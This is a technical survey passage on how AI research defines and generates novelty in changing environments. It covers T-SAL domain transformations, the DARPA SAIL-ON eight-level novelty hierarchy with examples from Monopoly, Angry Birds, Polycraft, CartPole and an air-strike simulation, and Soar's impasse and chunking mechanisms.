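An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take the action, and effects, which follow when the agent takes it. Pushing involves an agent, written ?ag, and a cart, written ?c, where the question mark indicates a variable. One precondition is that ?ag controls ?c. Another sets the variable ?force equal to the strength of the agent's push. The effect is to increase the velocity of ?c by ?force.

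T-SAL differs from its predecessors in ways that suit open worlds. Actions and events can create new objects during a run, events can happen at random, and each action has a named performer, so different agents can have different abilities. Molineaux and colleagues did not limit the language to what existing planners can handle.

They also replace the single problem with a scenario generator, which describes a distribution of starting states. One generator creates five blocks and gives each a random position between −20 and 20. Instead of a goal, a scenario generator has a formula for scoring each agent's performance. In one example, the score is minus the sum of the squared angles of all the poles an agent controls, so an upright pole contributes 0 and a pole at an angle of 0.1 contributes −0.01. A domain d and a scenario generator g together make up an environment, E = (d, g).

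### Edits to the rules and edits to the scenarios

R-transformations are edits to the domain, and T-transformations are edits to the scenario generator. The letters come from a 2006 theory of creativity by Wiggins, in which R is a set of rules that define a space of possibilities and T is a set of rules for exploring it. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations in four groups:

| Group | Number | What the edits add, remove or alter | Example in CartPole |
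|---|---|---|---|
| State space | 10 | Types and their parent types, constants, functions, axioms | Introduce a new type of block |
| Performer control | 6 | Actions, their preconditions and their effects | Let an agent switch to a nearby cart |
| Instantaneous change | 8 | Events, their triggers and effects, their probability and frequency | Jerk the pole sideways every 20 units of time |
| Durative change | 6 | Processes, their conditions and the changes they cause | Make the pole swing faster |

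Axioms define one property in terms of others. In CartPole, an axiom could define the pole as upright if its angle is between −0.1 and 0.1.

There are fewer T-transformations. The number given in the paper's text is five, but the paper defines six. They set the value of a function for particular objects, set a default value, add a generator of objects, add a generator of values, add a generator that assigns values to a function, or replace the performance formula. Removing a generator needs no edit of its own, because a new generator replaces any old one with the same name. T-transformations can also build a scenario generator from scratch. Molineaux and colleagues do this for Mudworld, where six rovers cross a six-by-six grid and each cell has a 30 per cent chance of being muddy.

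Applying an edit t to an environment E produces a new environment, apply(t, E). For a sequence of edits t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, each edit applies to the result of the one before:

E′ = apply(tₙ, … apply(t₂, apply(t₁, E)) …)

The novelty is the difference between E and E′, and the sequence of edits is one way to turn E into E′. The order of the edits can matter. Adding an action and then removing it leaves the environment without that action, while removing an action and then adding it back leaves it with no effects until further edits define them.

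### A budget for pushes

In the original CartPole, an agent can push as often as it likes. Molineaux and colleagues use four edits to limit this. The first creates a new quantity:

`AddFunction(PUSH-BUDGET)`

This is an R-transformation in the state-space group. Its full form would also specify that the function takes an agent and returns a number. The world now has a property called the push budget, but no action, event or process refers to it, so carts and poles move as before.

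`AddPrecondition(PUSH, (> (PUSH-BUDGET ?ag) ?force))`

The second edit adds a precondition to pushing. An agent can now push only if its remaining budget is greater than the force of the push.

`AddActionEffect(PUSH, (DECREASE (PUSH-BUDGET ?ag) ?force))`

In the third edit, a push still speeds up the cart, but it also subtracts its force from the agent's budget. Both edits belong to the performer-control group.

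`AddFluentGenerator(PUSH-BUDGET, AllPermutations([AGENTS], ConstantFunction(100)))`

The last edit gives every agent a budget of 100 at the start of each scenario. It is a T-transformation because it concerns the starting state. Strictly, the paper's rules for a well-formed environment also require a default value for every function, which would take a fifth edit.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and pushes with a force of 1, the default in one of the paper's examples. Each push reduces the budget by 1, leaving 1 after 99 pushes. Another push would require a budget greater than 1, so the agent gets 99 pushes rather than 100. An agent that pushes with a force of 10 gets nine.

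The limit works only if all its parts are present. Without the precondition, the agent could keep pushing as the budget fell below zero. Without the new effect, the budget would stay at 100 and never run out. An environment's formal definition can therefore differ from the original while the environment behaves identically for the agent.

### Replication and comparison

In earlier test environments for novelty, experts designed the changes by hand for a particular game or simulator. Molineaux and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to reproduce a study or draw general conclusions from several studies. With a shared language, another laboratory can start from the same description of CartPole, apply the same edits and obtain the same altered version.

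Every agent also faces the same novelty, whatever its history. The four edits define the push limit, so an evaluator can give the same altered CartPole to a planner and to an agent that learns by trial and error, and compare their scores. Molineaux and colleagues use the language to write formal tests for SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty.

So far, exact replication is possible only in theory. The paper notes that T-SAL still lacks a complete semantics for simulation, which would specify how a simulator should run a description. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) reports that nobody had yet built a T-SAL simulator. Until one exists, a programmer has to translate each edit into the code of an existing simulator, and two programmers may translate the same edit differently.

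### Generating novelties at random

Because the same edits apply to any environment in the language, a program can choose them at random. The group had already built such a program for an earlier set of 24 edits. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, by Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, describes that program and estimates how many altered environments a single edit can produce. For three tasks from a 2018 planning competition, the lower bounds are 42,794, 48,573 and 1,570,323. If a second edit offered as many choices as the first, the task with the largest bound would have about 2.5 trillion two-edit sequences. The counts include edits that make no difference, such as adding a type that no rule mentions.

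Most of these environments would make poor tests, so Dannenhauer and colleagues propose three conditions for filtering them. They state the conditions in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what has happened so far.

- A change is relevant if at least one policy performs differently in the two environments from the same starting state.
- It is noticeable if, under some policy, there is a set of possible histories that the agent almost always experiences in the altered environment (with probability above 1 − ε) and almost never in the original (below ε).
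- It is controllable if, in the altered environment, some policy does better than the policy that was best in the original.

Relevance excludes very little, since a novelty is relevant if it affects even one policy. Controllability is more demanding, although the printed formula only requires the new policy to do at least as well as the old best one. The old best policy would meet that requirement, so the intended condition must be the stricter one in the text.

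Controllability serves much the same purpose as regret does in the framework of Boult and colleagues. In CartPole, controllability excludes a sideways force too strong for any push to overcome, even though such a force is relevant and noticeable.

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested their generator on Data Network, the task with 1,570,323 possible alterations. They restricted the search to new effects that fitted the existing actions and events, which left 136 novelties. For each one, a planner made one plan using the new rules and another using the old, and the researchers ran both under the new rules. They counted the novelty as relevant if the two plans differed in cost.

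All 136 novelties passed, but the researchers had chosen starting states in which the altered action or event could occur. Their test also departs from their definition of relevance, which compares one policy in two environments, whereas the test compares two plans in one environment. In effect, it measures how much difference knowing the new rules makes, which is closer to controllability. They did not test controllability or noticeability separately, though any change in the rules is noticeable in principle when the agent sees everything in the task.

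The results also show that randomly generated novelties do not reliably make a task harder. The average cost in the original task was 647. A few novelties made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, and many had only a small effect. Only a few made them harder, and only slightly.

### People in the loop

Bercasio and colleagues therefore add a human developer to the process. The developer describes a game in T-SAL and has the generator produce at least 100 altered versions, then reads through them, picks a promising one, programs it into the real game and tests it on an agent. Each novelty took two to four hours, not counting the initial description.

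They tried this on Monopoly and on VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Their Monopoly agent normally won about 6,943 games out of 10,000 against three identical opponents. When players could move only if both dice showed the same number, its wins fell by about 27 per cent. When tenants had to pay rent only if the owner was in jail, its wins fell by more than 99 per cent. The VizDoom agent normally won 99.1 per cent of its games, but it won only 52.6 per cent when it lost one health point every seven turns.

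The generator can therefore suggest changes that seriously disrupt an agent. The experiment does not measure how often, because the developers chose candidates they expected to have an effect. A person still decides which suggestions become tests, so Bercasio and colleagues' description of the process as free of human bias is true only of the generation step.

The Monopoly work also showed that editing a game's description amounts to editing the game only if the description is accurate. The T-SAL file included extra turns after certain dice rolls, but the simulator had no such rule. The generator then produced novelties about extra turns that were too far removed from the actual game.

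### Changes in what the agent can observe

T-SAL cannot specify which parts of the world an agent can observe. Molineaux and colleagues describe this as a known failing and give the example of a robot that gains or loses awareness of its location through a GPS sensor. T-SAL can express a change in the robot's location, but not in its ability to observe that location.

The gap affects even the push budget. One laboratory might show the agent its remaining budget while another hides it. In the first, the agent could notice the new number at once and start to save its pushes. In the second, an agent with a force of 1 would find nothing unusual until it tried to push for the hundredth time. The four edits are the same in both laboratories, but the tasks are very different. To define the same novelty for every agent, the edits need a separate statement of what each agent can observe.

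Both accounts that preceded T-SAL covered perception. Langley includes perceptual processes in the environment. Dannenhauer and colleagues define a novelty as a triple (σ, σ_M, α), where σ is the original environment, σ_M is the modified one and α is an agent. Each environment has an observation function, which gives the probability that a particular agent will receive a particular observation in a given state. Their definition therefore accounts for an agent's sensors but not its history or knowledge. T-SAL describes in more detail how the world works, but it drops the observation function.

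### One change, several descriptions

The second limit that Molineaux and colleagues admit is that the description of a change depends on how the original environment was described. In CartPole, for example, if gravity is a function whose value the scenario generator supplies, raising it from 9.8 to 15 takes one T-transformation. If the number 9.8 is instead written into the process that moves the pole, the same change takes two R-transformations, one to remove the old formula and another to add the new one, even though the pole would move identically in both versions.

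The number of edits therefore does not reliably measure the size of a change, and even the division between R and T depends on the author's habits. Molineaux and colleagues report that such choices have sometimes changed a novelty's SAIL-ON type. They expect the problem to be worse for agents that learn their own descriptions, since an agent's description may fit all the observations and still differ from a human's.

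A more basic choice is what to include in the original description. Suppose a volcanic vent opens near Langley's underwater vehicle. If the description of the ocean contains no vents, the change requires new types, events and processes. A fuller description would include the opening of a vent as an event with a very low probability, which T-SAL allows. The vent would then be part of the original environment, and its opening would not be a transformation.

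Defining novelty as a difference between environments does not require the agent's history, but it does require an agreed description of the world before the change. A simulator's code provides that description, but nothing equivalent exists for the ocean, which is also a problem for world novelty.

### Later test environments

Later test environments use the same general idea, though not necessarily T-SAL. *NovelGym* describes a grid world in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. It formally defines the environment by its grid, entities, crafting recipes, states, actions, rules for moving between states and action costs. A transformation is a function v: E → E′ that can alter the layout, entities, recipes, actions, rules or costs, and users can combine transformations.

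One transformation in *NovelGym* sets the crafting table on fire, so the agent must fetch water before it can craft anything. All four test agents' success rates fell from 100 per cent to zero until they had adapted. Another transformation adds a chest containing all the necessary ingredients. Two of the agents look for a new approach only when one of their actions fails, so they ignored the chest, and the results table marks it as not a novelty for them. *NovelGym* therefore defines transformations without reference to agents, but reserves the word "novelty" for transformations that are new to a particular agent.

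*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to language models that handle customers' requests by calling software tools, though it cites neither Langley nor Molineaux and colleagues. It represents an online shop as a graph whose nodes are items of data, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and whose links are relations or tools that lead from one item to another. Edits to the graph add a capability (such as paying in instalments), add a shortcut (such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to past purchases) or remove tools.

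Each new version must keep everything that the edit does not explicitly remove, and a change to one part must carry through to the parts that depend on it. A language model proposes the edits and turns the new graph into working code, which automatic tests then check. This automates the step that Bercasio and colleagues had to do by hand. Li and colleagues started from a single shop and produced 50 sequences of four versions each, including the original. In 96 per cent of the versions, the tools had no defects.

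They then tested five models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 56 per cent of its task stages in the original shop, 65 per cent after the added capability, 77 per cent after the shortcuts and 45 per cent after the removals. Its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 in the original to 20.6 after the removals, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. Giving the models records of their work in earlier versions of the shop usually reduced tool calls but often lowered success rates, because some of what they had learned was out of date.

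Li and colleagues interpret the differences from the original shop as measures of separate abilities, because they say a single edit separates each version from the original. But their edits accumulate, so the version with tools removed also has the new capability and the shortcuts. They also generate new tasks for each version. The fall from 56 to 45 per cent therefore combines the effects of three edits and a different set of tasks. To isolate the effect of removing a tool, they would need to make only that edit and keep the same tasks. In T-SAL's terms, they would apply one R-transformation and leave the scenario generator unchanged.

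## The eight levels of novelty in the DARPA programme

Thousands of altered environments may all test the same kind of novelty. If every test of a CartPole agent changes a mass or a length, a good score is little evidence of how the agent would cope with a second cart or a rival player. The SAIL-ON teams therefore sorted novelties by which element of the world is new.

### From nine varieties to eight levels

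In 2019, DARPA showed prospective bidders a draft hierarchy with nine kinds of novelty: object classes, attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The agency intended the list to cover degrees of novelty as well as types, and it wanted bidders to generate matching situations of increasing difficulty. It conceded that the hierarchy "may not be accurate in multiple aspects, such as the order of levels". Some levels might be missing or redundant, and the draft left out other dimensions that could matter, such as how often a novelty occurs and whether it is local or global. Bidders could propose their own hierarchy if they gave examples of every level in their chosen domain and at least one other.

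A Novelty Working Group that met weekly revised the draft. In *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (2022), the Navy researchers Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues credit teams at 17 institutions, one of them co-led by Langley, and a few individuals, including Dietterich. The revised list, which appears in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2022), has eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

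The biggest change was that object classes, attributes and representations were no longer separate levels. Instead, the group defined every level as new classes, attributes or representations of something. In a Minecraft-like game, for example, a fence can be a new class of object, a birch that yields no rubber is a tree with a new attribute, and a scrambled item name is a new representation of a familiar thing. Eight levels with three forms each make 24 combinations. The group also removed capabilities and context from the list of levels and added agents, actions and events.

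### What each level covers

The table gives the definitions in simplified form, with the phase of the programme to which the working group assigned each level.

| Tier | Level | What is new | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | 1. Objects | Something that pursues no goal | 1 |
| Single entities | 2. Agents | Something that pursues a goal, other than the agent under test | 2 |
| Single entities | 3. Actions | How another agent behaves in pursuit of a goal | 2 |
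| Multiple entities | 4. Relations | A static property of the relationship between entities | 2 |
| Multiple entities | 5. Interactions | A dynamic property of behaviour that affects several entities | 2 |
| Complex phenomena | 6. Rules, or environments | A constraint on all entities, or a condition that belongs to no particular entity | 3 |
| Complex phenomena | 7. Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | 3 |
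| Complex phenomena | 8. Events | A series of changes that no agent deliberately brings about | 3 |

The tiers reflect how the elements of a world combine. Doctor and colleagues explain that separate entities have static relations and dynamic interactions, which together produce complex phenomena such as events. Goals fit this scheme poorly because a goal can belong to a single agent. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a table from January 2022 that puts goals in the top tier, but their own text groups goals with individual elements and groups events with properties of several elements, leaving only environments in the top tier.

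The same table includes guidance for the teams that built novelties. A pendulum's swing is not an action, because a pendulum has no goal, but random exploration can count as a goal. The guidance allows for disagreement about what "goal-oriented" means. It also distinguishes object novelty from "instance" novelty, which is another object of a familiar type.

Level six has two names with different meanings. Doctor and colleagues call it "rules", defined as global constraints on all entities. The January 2022 table calls it "environments", meaning elements that are independent of any specific entity and may affect the whole task. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) still uses "rules". Neither meaning includes the other, since a ban on firing before noon is hardly an environmental condition, and a patch of wind in one corner of a map does not constrain every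 entity. Kejriwal and Thomas treat the two as separate categories in their plans for Monopoly. Moving an agent trained on the American board to the British one would be an environment novelty. They suggest that rule changes could, at the extreme, turn Monopoly into a different game.

### The levels in five test domains

Several teams made examples for each level. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives examples for Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) gives examples for Polycraft, a Minecraft-like world where the task is again to craft a pogo stick. The paper uses ten categories rather than eight because it keeps attributes and representations separate.

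The military examples come from *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulation where an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. The CartPole examples are illustrations by Molineaux and colleagues and did not come from the programme's own CartPole generator. The Monopoly examples come from Kejriwal and Thomas, who did not use the eight levels, so the examples are placed in the table according to the levels' definitions.

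| Level | Monopoly | Angry Birds | Polycraft | CartPole | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A third die | A pig or block of a new colour | A fence blocks access to trees | Blocks start at twice the speed | A civilian town near the target |
| Agents | None given | A fan blows objects sideways | A thief steals the agent's items | Other agents push with a different force | Missiles have a longer range |
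| Actions | None given | Air Turbulence pushes up harder | A rival starts to trade | Agents can transfer a cart's velocity to blocks | Launchers become mobile |
| Relations | None given | The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | Traders appear in different areas | Carts must keep a minimum distance from blocks | A launcher stands closer to a no-fire site |
| Interactions | Planned: players collude | Round wooden objects become magnetic | Traders are sometimes busy | An agent can switch carts | A sensor sends false data |
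| Rules or environments | Planned: the British board | Gravity is upside down | Wind moves the player | A jolt tilts the poles every 20 units of time | All entities must respect no-fire zones |
| Goals | None given | Air Turbulence pushes down instead of up | The rival seeks different resources | The score rewards lasting longer | Launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | None given | A storm follows the death of the first bird | Trees rot and regrow | A moving anomaly pulls on moving carts | An enemy jet appears midway |

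The normal game in *NovPhy* includes Air Turbulence, which pushes upwards on any object that passes through it. Gamage and colleagues treat it as an agent with a goal. A stronger push is an action novelty, because the agent does the same thing with more force, while a downward push is a goal novelty, because the agent's goal is now to move objects down. Both could be made by changing a single number, the vertical force, either doubling it for the action novelty or reversing its sign for the goal novelty.

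Examples involving moving air appear at five of the eight levels. In Angry Birds, a fan counts as an agent novelty, a stronger updraught as an action novelty, a reversed updraught as a goal novelty, and a storm as an event novelty. In Polycraft, wind counts as an environment novelty. None of these choices is clearly wrong, given the guidance on goal-oriented behaviour. But comparing results on "agent novelties" across the two games would mean comparing very different things, since the novelty is a fan in Angry Birds and a thief in Polycraft.

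An increase in missile range in the air-strike simulation is a novelty at the agent level, because Chadwick and colleagues count the launchers as entities with goals. The agent has learned a route that stays out of range of both launchers. When the range increases, the enemy shoots the jet down. The agent does not recognise the change and sends more aircraft, which are also shot down. Chadwick and colleagues propose easy, medium and hard versions, with average ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. Teams throughout the programme also divided levels into grades of difficulty.

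Other entries in the military list are harder to explain. A launcher that becomes mobile is an action novelty, but one that also drives towards the jet is an interaction novelty. A sensor that stops transmitting is a relation novelty, presumably because the broken link is static, while one that transmits false data is an interaction novelty. An additional missile launcher is an agent novelty, but an additional enemy jet that arrives midway is an event novelty, even though fighter jets also count as entities with goals. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties fit more than one level and assign each to the level that fits best.

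### Monopoly and the older categories

The Monopoly column is nearly empty because Kejriwal and Thomas sort their novelties by class, attribute and representation, the first three categories in the 2019 draft. Gamage and colleagues report that the Monopoly generator covers the first three levels, which in their list are objects, agents and actions. They probably matched the level numbers from one list to the names in another. Their examples are extra dice and a shuffled board, which involve no new agents or actions.

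A third die makes it impossible to roll from Park Place to Boardwalk, two squares ahead, because the lowest roll becomes three. With two dice, a player can make that move by rolling two ones, which has a probability of 1/36. Kejriwal and Thomas count the third die as a class novelty, though they describe it as a new entity from an existing class. The 2022 guidance would exclude it as an instance novelty.

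Attribute novelties suit Monopoly because most squares have a price, a rent and a colour. In one such novelty, every coloured property except Boardwalk and Park Place turns green, which reduces the colour groups from eight to two. Different players usually acquire Boardwalk and Park Place, and neither will sell. Every player also collects $200 on each circuit of the board, so the game tends to go on forever.

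Kejriwal and Thomas define representation novelty as a change in how entities and features are specified, such as turning the picture in Angry Birds upside down. They consider it less relevant to their Monopoly simulator because agents there receive symbols instead of pictures. They offer scrambling the board and lengthening some of its squares as substitutes. In one version, each of the two tax squares extends over five squares, so a player can pay the $200 tax several times in one circuit and would be wise to keep more cash in hand. This change is closer to a new attribute, because a pure change of representation would leave the best strategy the same once an agent had learned to read the new notation.

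### Levels with nothing to apply to

Researchers had to add elements to two of the domains because some levels require them. The pigs in Angry Birds are passive objects, which leaves the player as the only agent, so Gamage and colleagues added Air Turbulence to the normal game. Ordinary CartPole has no other agents either, so the examples by Molineaux and colleagues depend on their expanded version.

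The air-strike simulation, by contrast, has plenty of agents, but Chadwick and colleagues found few meaningful examples of rules, goals and events because the scenario is so simple. Doctor and colleagues accept that some domains will lack some elements. A claim to cover all eight levels may therefore depend on a domain that its developers modified for that purpose.

### Tests for objects and relations

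Molineaux and colleagues wrote formal tests, each of which determines whether a sequence of T-SAL edits belongs to a given level. They warn that others may reasonably disagree with these tests, because the verbal definitions were informal and the teams had applied them by different standards.

A sequence passes the object test if it contains any of these edits:

- It adds a type of object, or changes which broader type an object belongs to.
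- It adds a function (a property or relation) that applies to objects.
- It changes the starting values of such a function.

The function must also be relevant, meaning it appears in the precondition of an action, the trigger of an event, the condition of a process or the formula that scores performance. In one example, blocks start with a velocity of 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1, which takes a single edit to the starting values of a property of blocks.

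Painting the blocks green would fail the test unless some rule or the scoring formula referred to colour. In Monopoly the rules for building refer to colour, so recolouring Boardwalk alone would pass. The harmless recolouring of both Boardwalk and Park Place would also pass, because the test checks whether an attribute matters in the game, but not whether the particular change to it matters.

The relation test requires a static function that involves at least two entities, either objects or agents. A function is static if no action, event or process changes its value. The edits may create the function, change its starting values, or add it to or remove it from a precondition, trigger or condition.

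To illustrate this, Molineaux and colleagues impose a minimum distance between carts and blocks. The first edit creates the function:

`AddFunction(MIN-DIST, [?B, ?C], [BLOCK, CART], REAL)`

The function gives a number for each pair of a block ?B and a cart ?C, and another edit sets that number at random between 0 and 1. Further edits add preconditions to pushing that are intended to keep each cart at least that far from each block. The sequence of edits is a relation novelty because each distance involves two entities and nothing changes it during a run.

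The printed formula is looser than this definition because it joins the conditions for actions, events and processes with "or" instead of "and". A function therefore counts as static if actions change it but events do not. In the interaction example, an agent can switch to a nearby cart. This new action changes which agent controls which cart, so control is no longer static under the definition. Under the printed formula, control still counts as static because no event changes it, so the example is a relation novelty as well as an interaction novelty.

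### One edit, two levels

Molineaux and colleagues say the working group intended the levels to be mutually exclusive, but their tests allow overlap even with the formula corrected. The minimum-distance edit also passes the object test because it adds a relevant function that applies to blocks, which are objects. The function is relevant because it appears in a precondition of pushing.

Other relation novelties also count as object or agent novelties. A function that relates two entities must apply to at least one object or agent, and any relevant new function that applies to an object or agent passes the object or agent test. So creating a relevant relation also creates an object or agent novelty, as does changing a relation's starting values. Only relation novelties that add an existing relation to a rule or remove it from one can avoid this overlap.

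Molineaux and colleagues present the budget for pushes in CartPole as an example of an action novelty, but it fails their action test. The test requires that the agent under test be unable to perform the changed action, because this level concerns the behaviour of other agents. Every agent gets a budget, including the one under test. The budget does qualify as an agent novelty, since it adds a relevant property of agents.

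An evaluator could make the levels exclusive by assigning each novelty to the highest level whose test it passes. The minimum distance would then count only as a relation novelty. But that rule would treat the order of the levels as meaningful, and Molineaux and colleagues say that no hierarchical relationship is required or expected. They keep the word "hierarchy" for historical reasons.

Other researchers did not require each novelty to belong to only one level. DARPA originally asked generator teams to identify the "level(s)" of each novelty, and Goel and colleagues note that a novelty may belong to several of their categories. Overlap is harmless if the levels serve as a checklist, but it matters when researchers compare average scores by level, because moving a few novelties from one level to another can change the averages even if the agent stays the same.

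A novelty's level can also depend on how the environment is described, as Molineaux and colleagues observed. In Angry Birds, for example, Gamage and colleagues class the slingshot's move to the right-hand side as a relation novelty because its position relative to the other objects has changed. A T-SAL description might instead store each object's coordinates separately. Each position would then involve only one entity, so the move would fail the relation test and pass the object test if position was relevant. With a function that records which objects are to the left of which others, the move would pass both tests, although the player's task would be the same.

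### Whose goals change

The formal test for goal novelty is the simplest. A sequence of edits t passes if it replaces the formula that scores performance:

hasGoalNovelty(t) ⇔ t contains a `ReplacePerformanceCalculation` edit

The verbal definition instead concerns a change in the goals of agents other than the one under test. The mismatch arises because T-SAL describes what agents can do but not how they decide what to do. The closest thing to a goal in the language is the scoring formula. It contains a variable, ?AG, that can stand for any agent, so the same formula can score the agent under test or a rival. Replacing the formula changes what counts as success for other agents, which is presumably why Molineaux and colleagues used it to represent those agents' goals.

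As a result, the test admits changes that the verbal definition excludes. In the paper's example, the new score is the time that has passed, so every agent, including the one under test, now has the goal of lasting without winning or losing. The verbal definition allows the agent under test to have a new goal only in domains where a teammate announces it. Chadwick and colleagues rule this out altogether, because it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The test would even admit a formula that doubled every score, although this would give no agent a reason to behave differently.

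The test also misses changes that the definition includes. Suppose the rival in Polycraft starts to collect diamonds first, but the scoring stays the same. Goel and colleagues class this as a goal novelty, and it can matter a great deal because the rival may take all the diamonds before the agent gets any. But the sequence fails the formal test because no edit replaced the scoring formula.

A stricter test could require the new scoring formula to score rivals differently but leave the score of the agent under test unchanged. T-SAL allows this because scoring formulas can contain conditions. The test would still miss a rival whose program had changed but whose score had not, because T-SAL cannot describe an agent's program.

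### Guidance for test design

Gamage and colleagues defend the hierarchy on practical grounds. They argue that it helps designers create a wide range of novelties and identify the kinds an agent cannot handle. Neither purpose requires the levels to be mutually exclusive or correctly ordered.

The levels helped them cover more kinds of novelty in their own test environment. They designed one novelty for each level and applied it to five physical situations: a single force, several forces, rolling, falling and sliding. This produced 40 combinations, with 350 tasks for each. They designed the tasks so that no solution could avoid the effects of the novelty. By their count, several earlier test environments covered only the first one, two or three levels. Without a list of levels, designers could easily keep adding new objects and never test a change in another agent's behaviour.

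Goel and colleagues provide the evidence that levels help to identify weaknesses. Their evaluation used 288 novelties, 72 of which the evaluation team kept secret from the agent's developers. A trial counted as a correct detection if the agent reported novelty after the change and not before it. The basic agent, which relied on logical rules, detected novelty correctly in 96 per cent of trials with object novelties, but only 61 per cent with action novelties and 70 per cent with goal novelties.

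Both weaker categories concern how other agents behave. When Goel and colleagues added a component that learned the normal behaviour of the other characters, detection rose to 74 per cent for actions and 96 per cent for goals. They ran each version of the agent only once, so small differences between categories may be due to chance, but the improvement for goals is large. Sorting the results by category showed a weakness that was not visible in the overall detection rate of 83 per cent.

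Within a single category, however, detection depended heavily on what the agent had to do to discover the change. In one novelty, the rival gained the ability to trade. In one variant it also began to behave like a trader, and the new component detected the change quickly. In another it behaved as usual and traded only if the agent approached it, and the component never detected the change. The levels cannot separate these variants because they sort novelties by what has changed.

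## Novelty as a failure of the agent's own knowledge

Researchers who build agents around explicit knowledge define novelty by the gaps and errors in that knowledge. In their view, something is novel to an agent if the agent cannot derive it from what it knows, predict it, or plan around it. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that its rival never trades, and so have no reason to approach the rival and find out.

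This view comes from work on cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is the part of an agent that stays the same across tasks: its memories, decision procedure and ways of learning. The knowledge for a particular task comes from programmers, instructors or experience. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures, and it has a built-in response for when an agent lacks the knowledge to proceed.

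### How Soar handles an impasse

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar organises an agent's behaviour into operators. An operator can be an external action, such as moving forward, or an internal one, such as adding two numbers. Suppose that a Soar agent is playing the Polycraft game, in which it has to craft a pogo stick, and needs wood. It makes a decision in four steps:

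1. Soar puts what the agent perceives into working memory, which also holds the agent's current goals.
2. Rules propose operators. A rule for breaking trees fires once for every tree in view, so two trees produce two operators.
3. Other rules compare the operators and create preferences. A preference can rank one operator above another, treat two as equal, or reject one.
4. Once no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure examines the preferences. If they are enough to choose an operator, Soar selects it, and further rules carry it out.

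If the agent lacks the knowledge to complete these steps, an impasse arises. Laird lists three types:

| Impasse | What happens | What the agent usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | An idea of what it could do |
| Operator tie or conflict | The preferences are insufficient or contradictory | A reason to choose one operator over the others |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next | Knowledge of how to carry it out |

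With two trees and no rule for choosing between them, the agent reaches a tie. Soar responds by creating a substate (called a subgoal in earlier papers), which is a separate workspace for resolving the tie. The agent can use everything it knows there, including its memories and its ability to plan. It might imagine walking to each tree and find that one is closer. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another substate below the first. The impasse ends as soon as a decision becomes possible, even if that happens only because someone has cut down one of the trees.

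Soar then stores the solution through chunking, which *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) defines as a mechanism that "acquires rules from goal-based experience". Soar traces back through the reasoning in the substate to find which facts about the original situation the solution depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the solution becomes its action. In this example, the new rule would include the distances to the trees but not their colour, because no step of the reasoning used colour. The next time the agent has to choose between a near tree and a far one, the rule fires and there is no impasse.

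The same mechanism can produce rules that propose, compare or carry out operators, depending on what the agent worked out in the substate. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) collects early examples.

### Why chunking is not enough

Chunking alone makes an agent faster but adds no new knowledge about the world. Every rule it produces follows from knowledge the agent already used in the substate. Suppose that birches, which yield no rubber, appear in the game, but according to the agent's rules every tree yields rubber. The agent plans to tap the nearest tree, which is a birch, and chunking stores that preference, so the agent will repeat the mistake more quickly.

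Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, in which a system explains one solved example and generalises from the explanation. Laird writes that the latest version of chunking ensures that new rules are "correct relative to the reasoning in the substate". If that reasoning starts from a false belief, the new rule will reflect the error. In *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, Laird and colleagues (1990) note that explanation-based learning requires a complete and correct description of the task, which an agent in a changed world lacks.

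To learn about the change, the agent needs new information in the substate. In the 1990 paper, this information comes from outside guidance, in a task where a robot arm moves real blocks in view of a camera. The agent can also use its memory of past episodes to work out what its actions actually did, or it can guess. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that chunking can produce inductive learning if the agent takes inductive steps in the substate. For example, after failing with one birch, an agent might guess that no birch yields rubber, and chunking would turn the guess into a rule.

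The agent must also keep the old, false rule from causing harm. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposes correcting the agent's decisions instead of its long-term knowledge. In the birch example, the agent would learn a preference against tapping birches that overrides the old one, while the old rule stays in memory. This requires no change to Soar, but something must first alert the agent to its mistake, because false preferences can lead to a confident decision instead of the impasse that missing or contradictory preferences cause.

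### Langley's four components

Langley's statement of the problem of open-world learning asks for more than a response to impasses. Langley starts from three givens:

- an agent architecture that uses expertise to operate in a range of environments;
- expertise that gives acceptable performance in those environments;
- limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes reduce performance.

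The task is to find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again. Langley assumes that the changes last long enough to be worth learning about and leave most of the environment as it was, so relearning everything would be wasteful. He also thinks that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, is impractical on its own for physical agents because it can take millions of runs.

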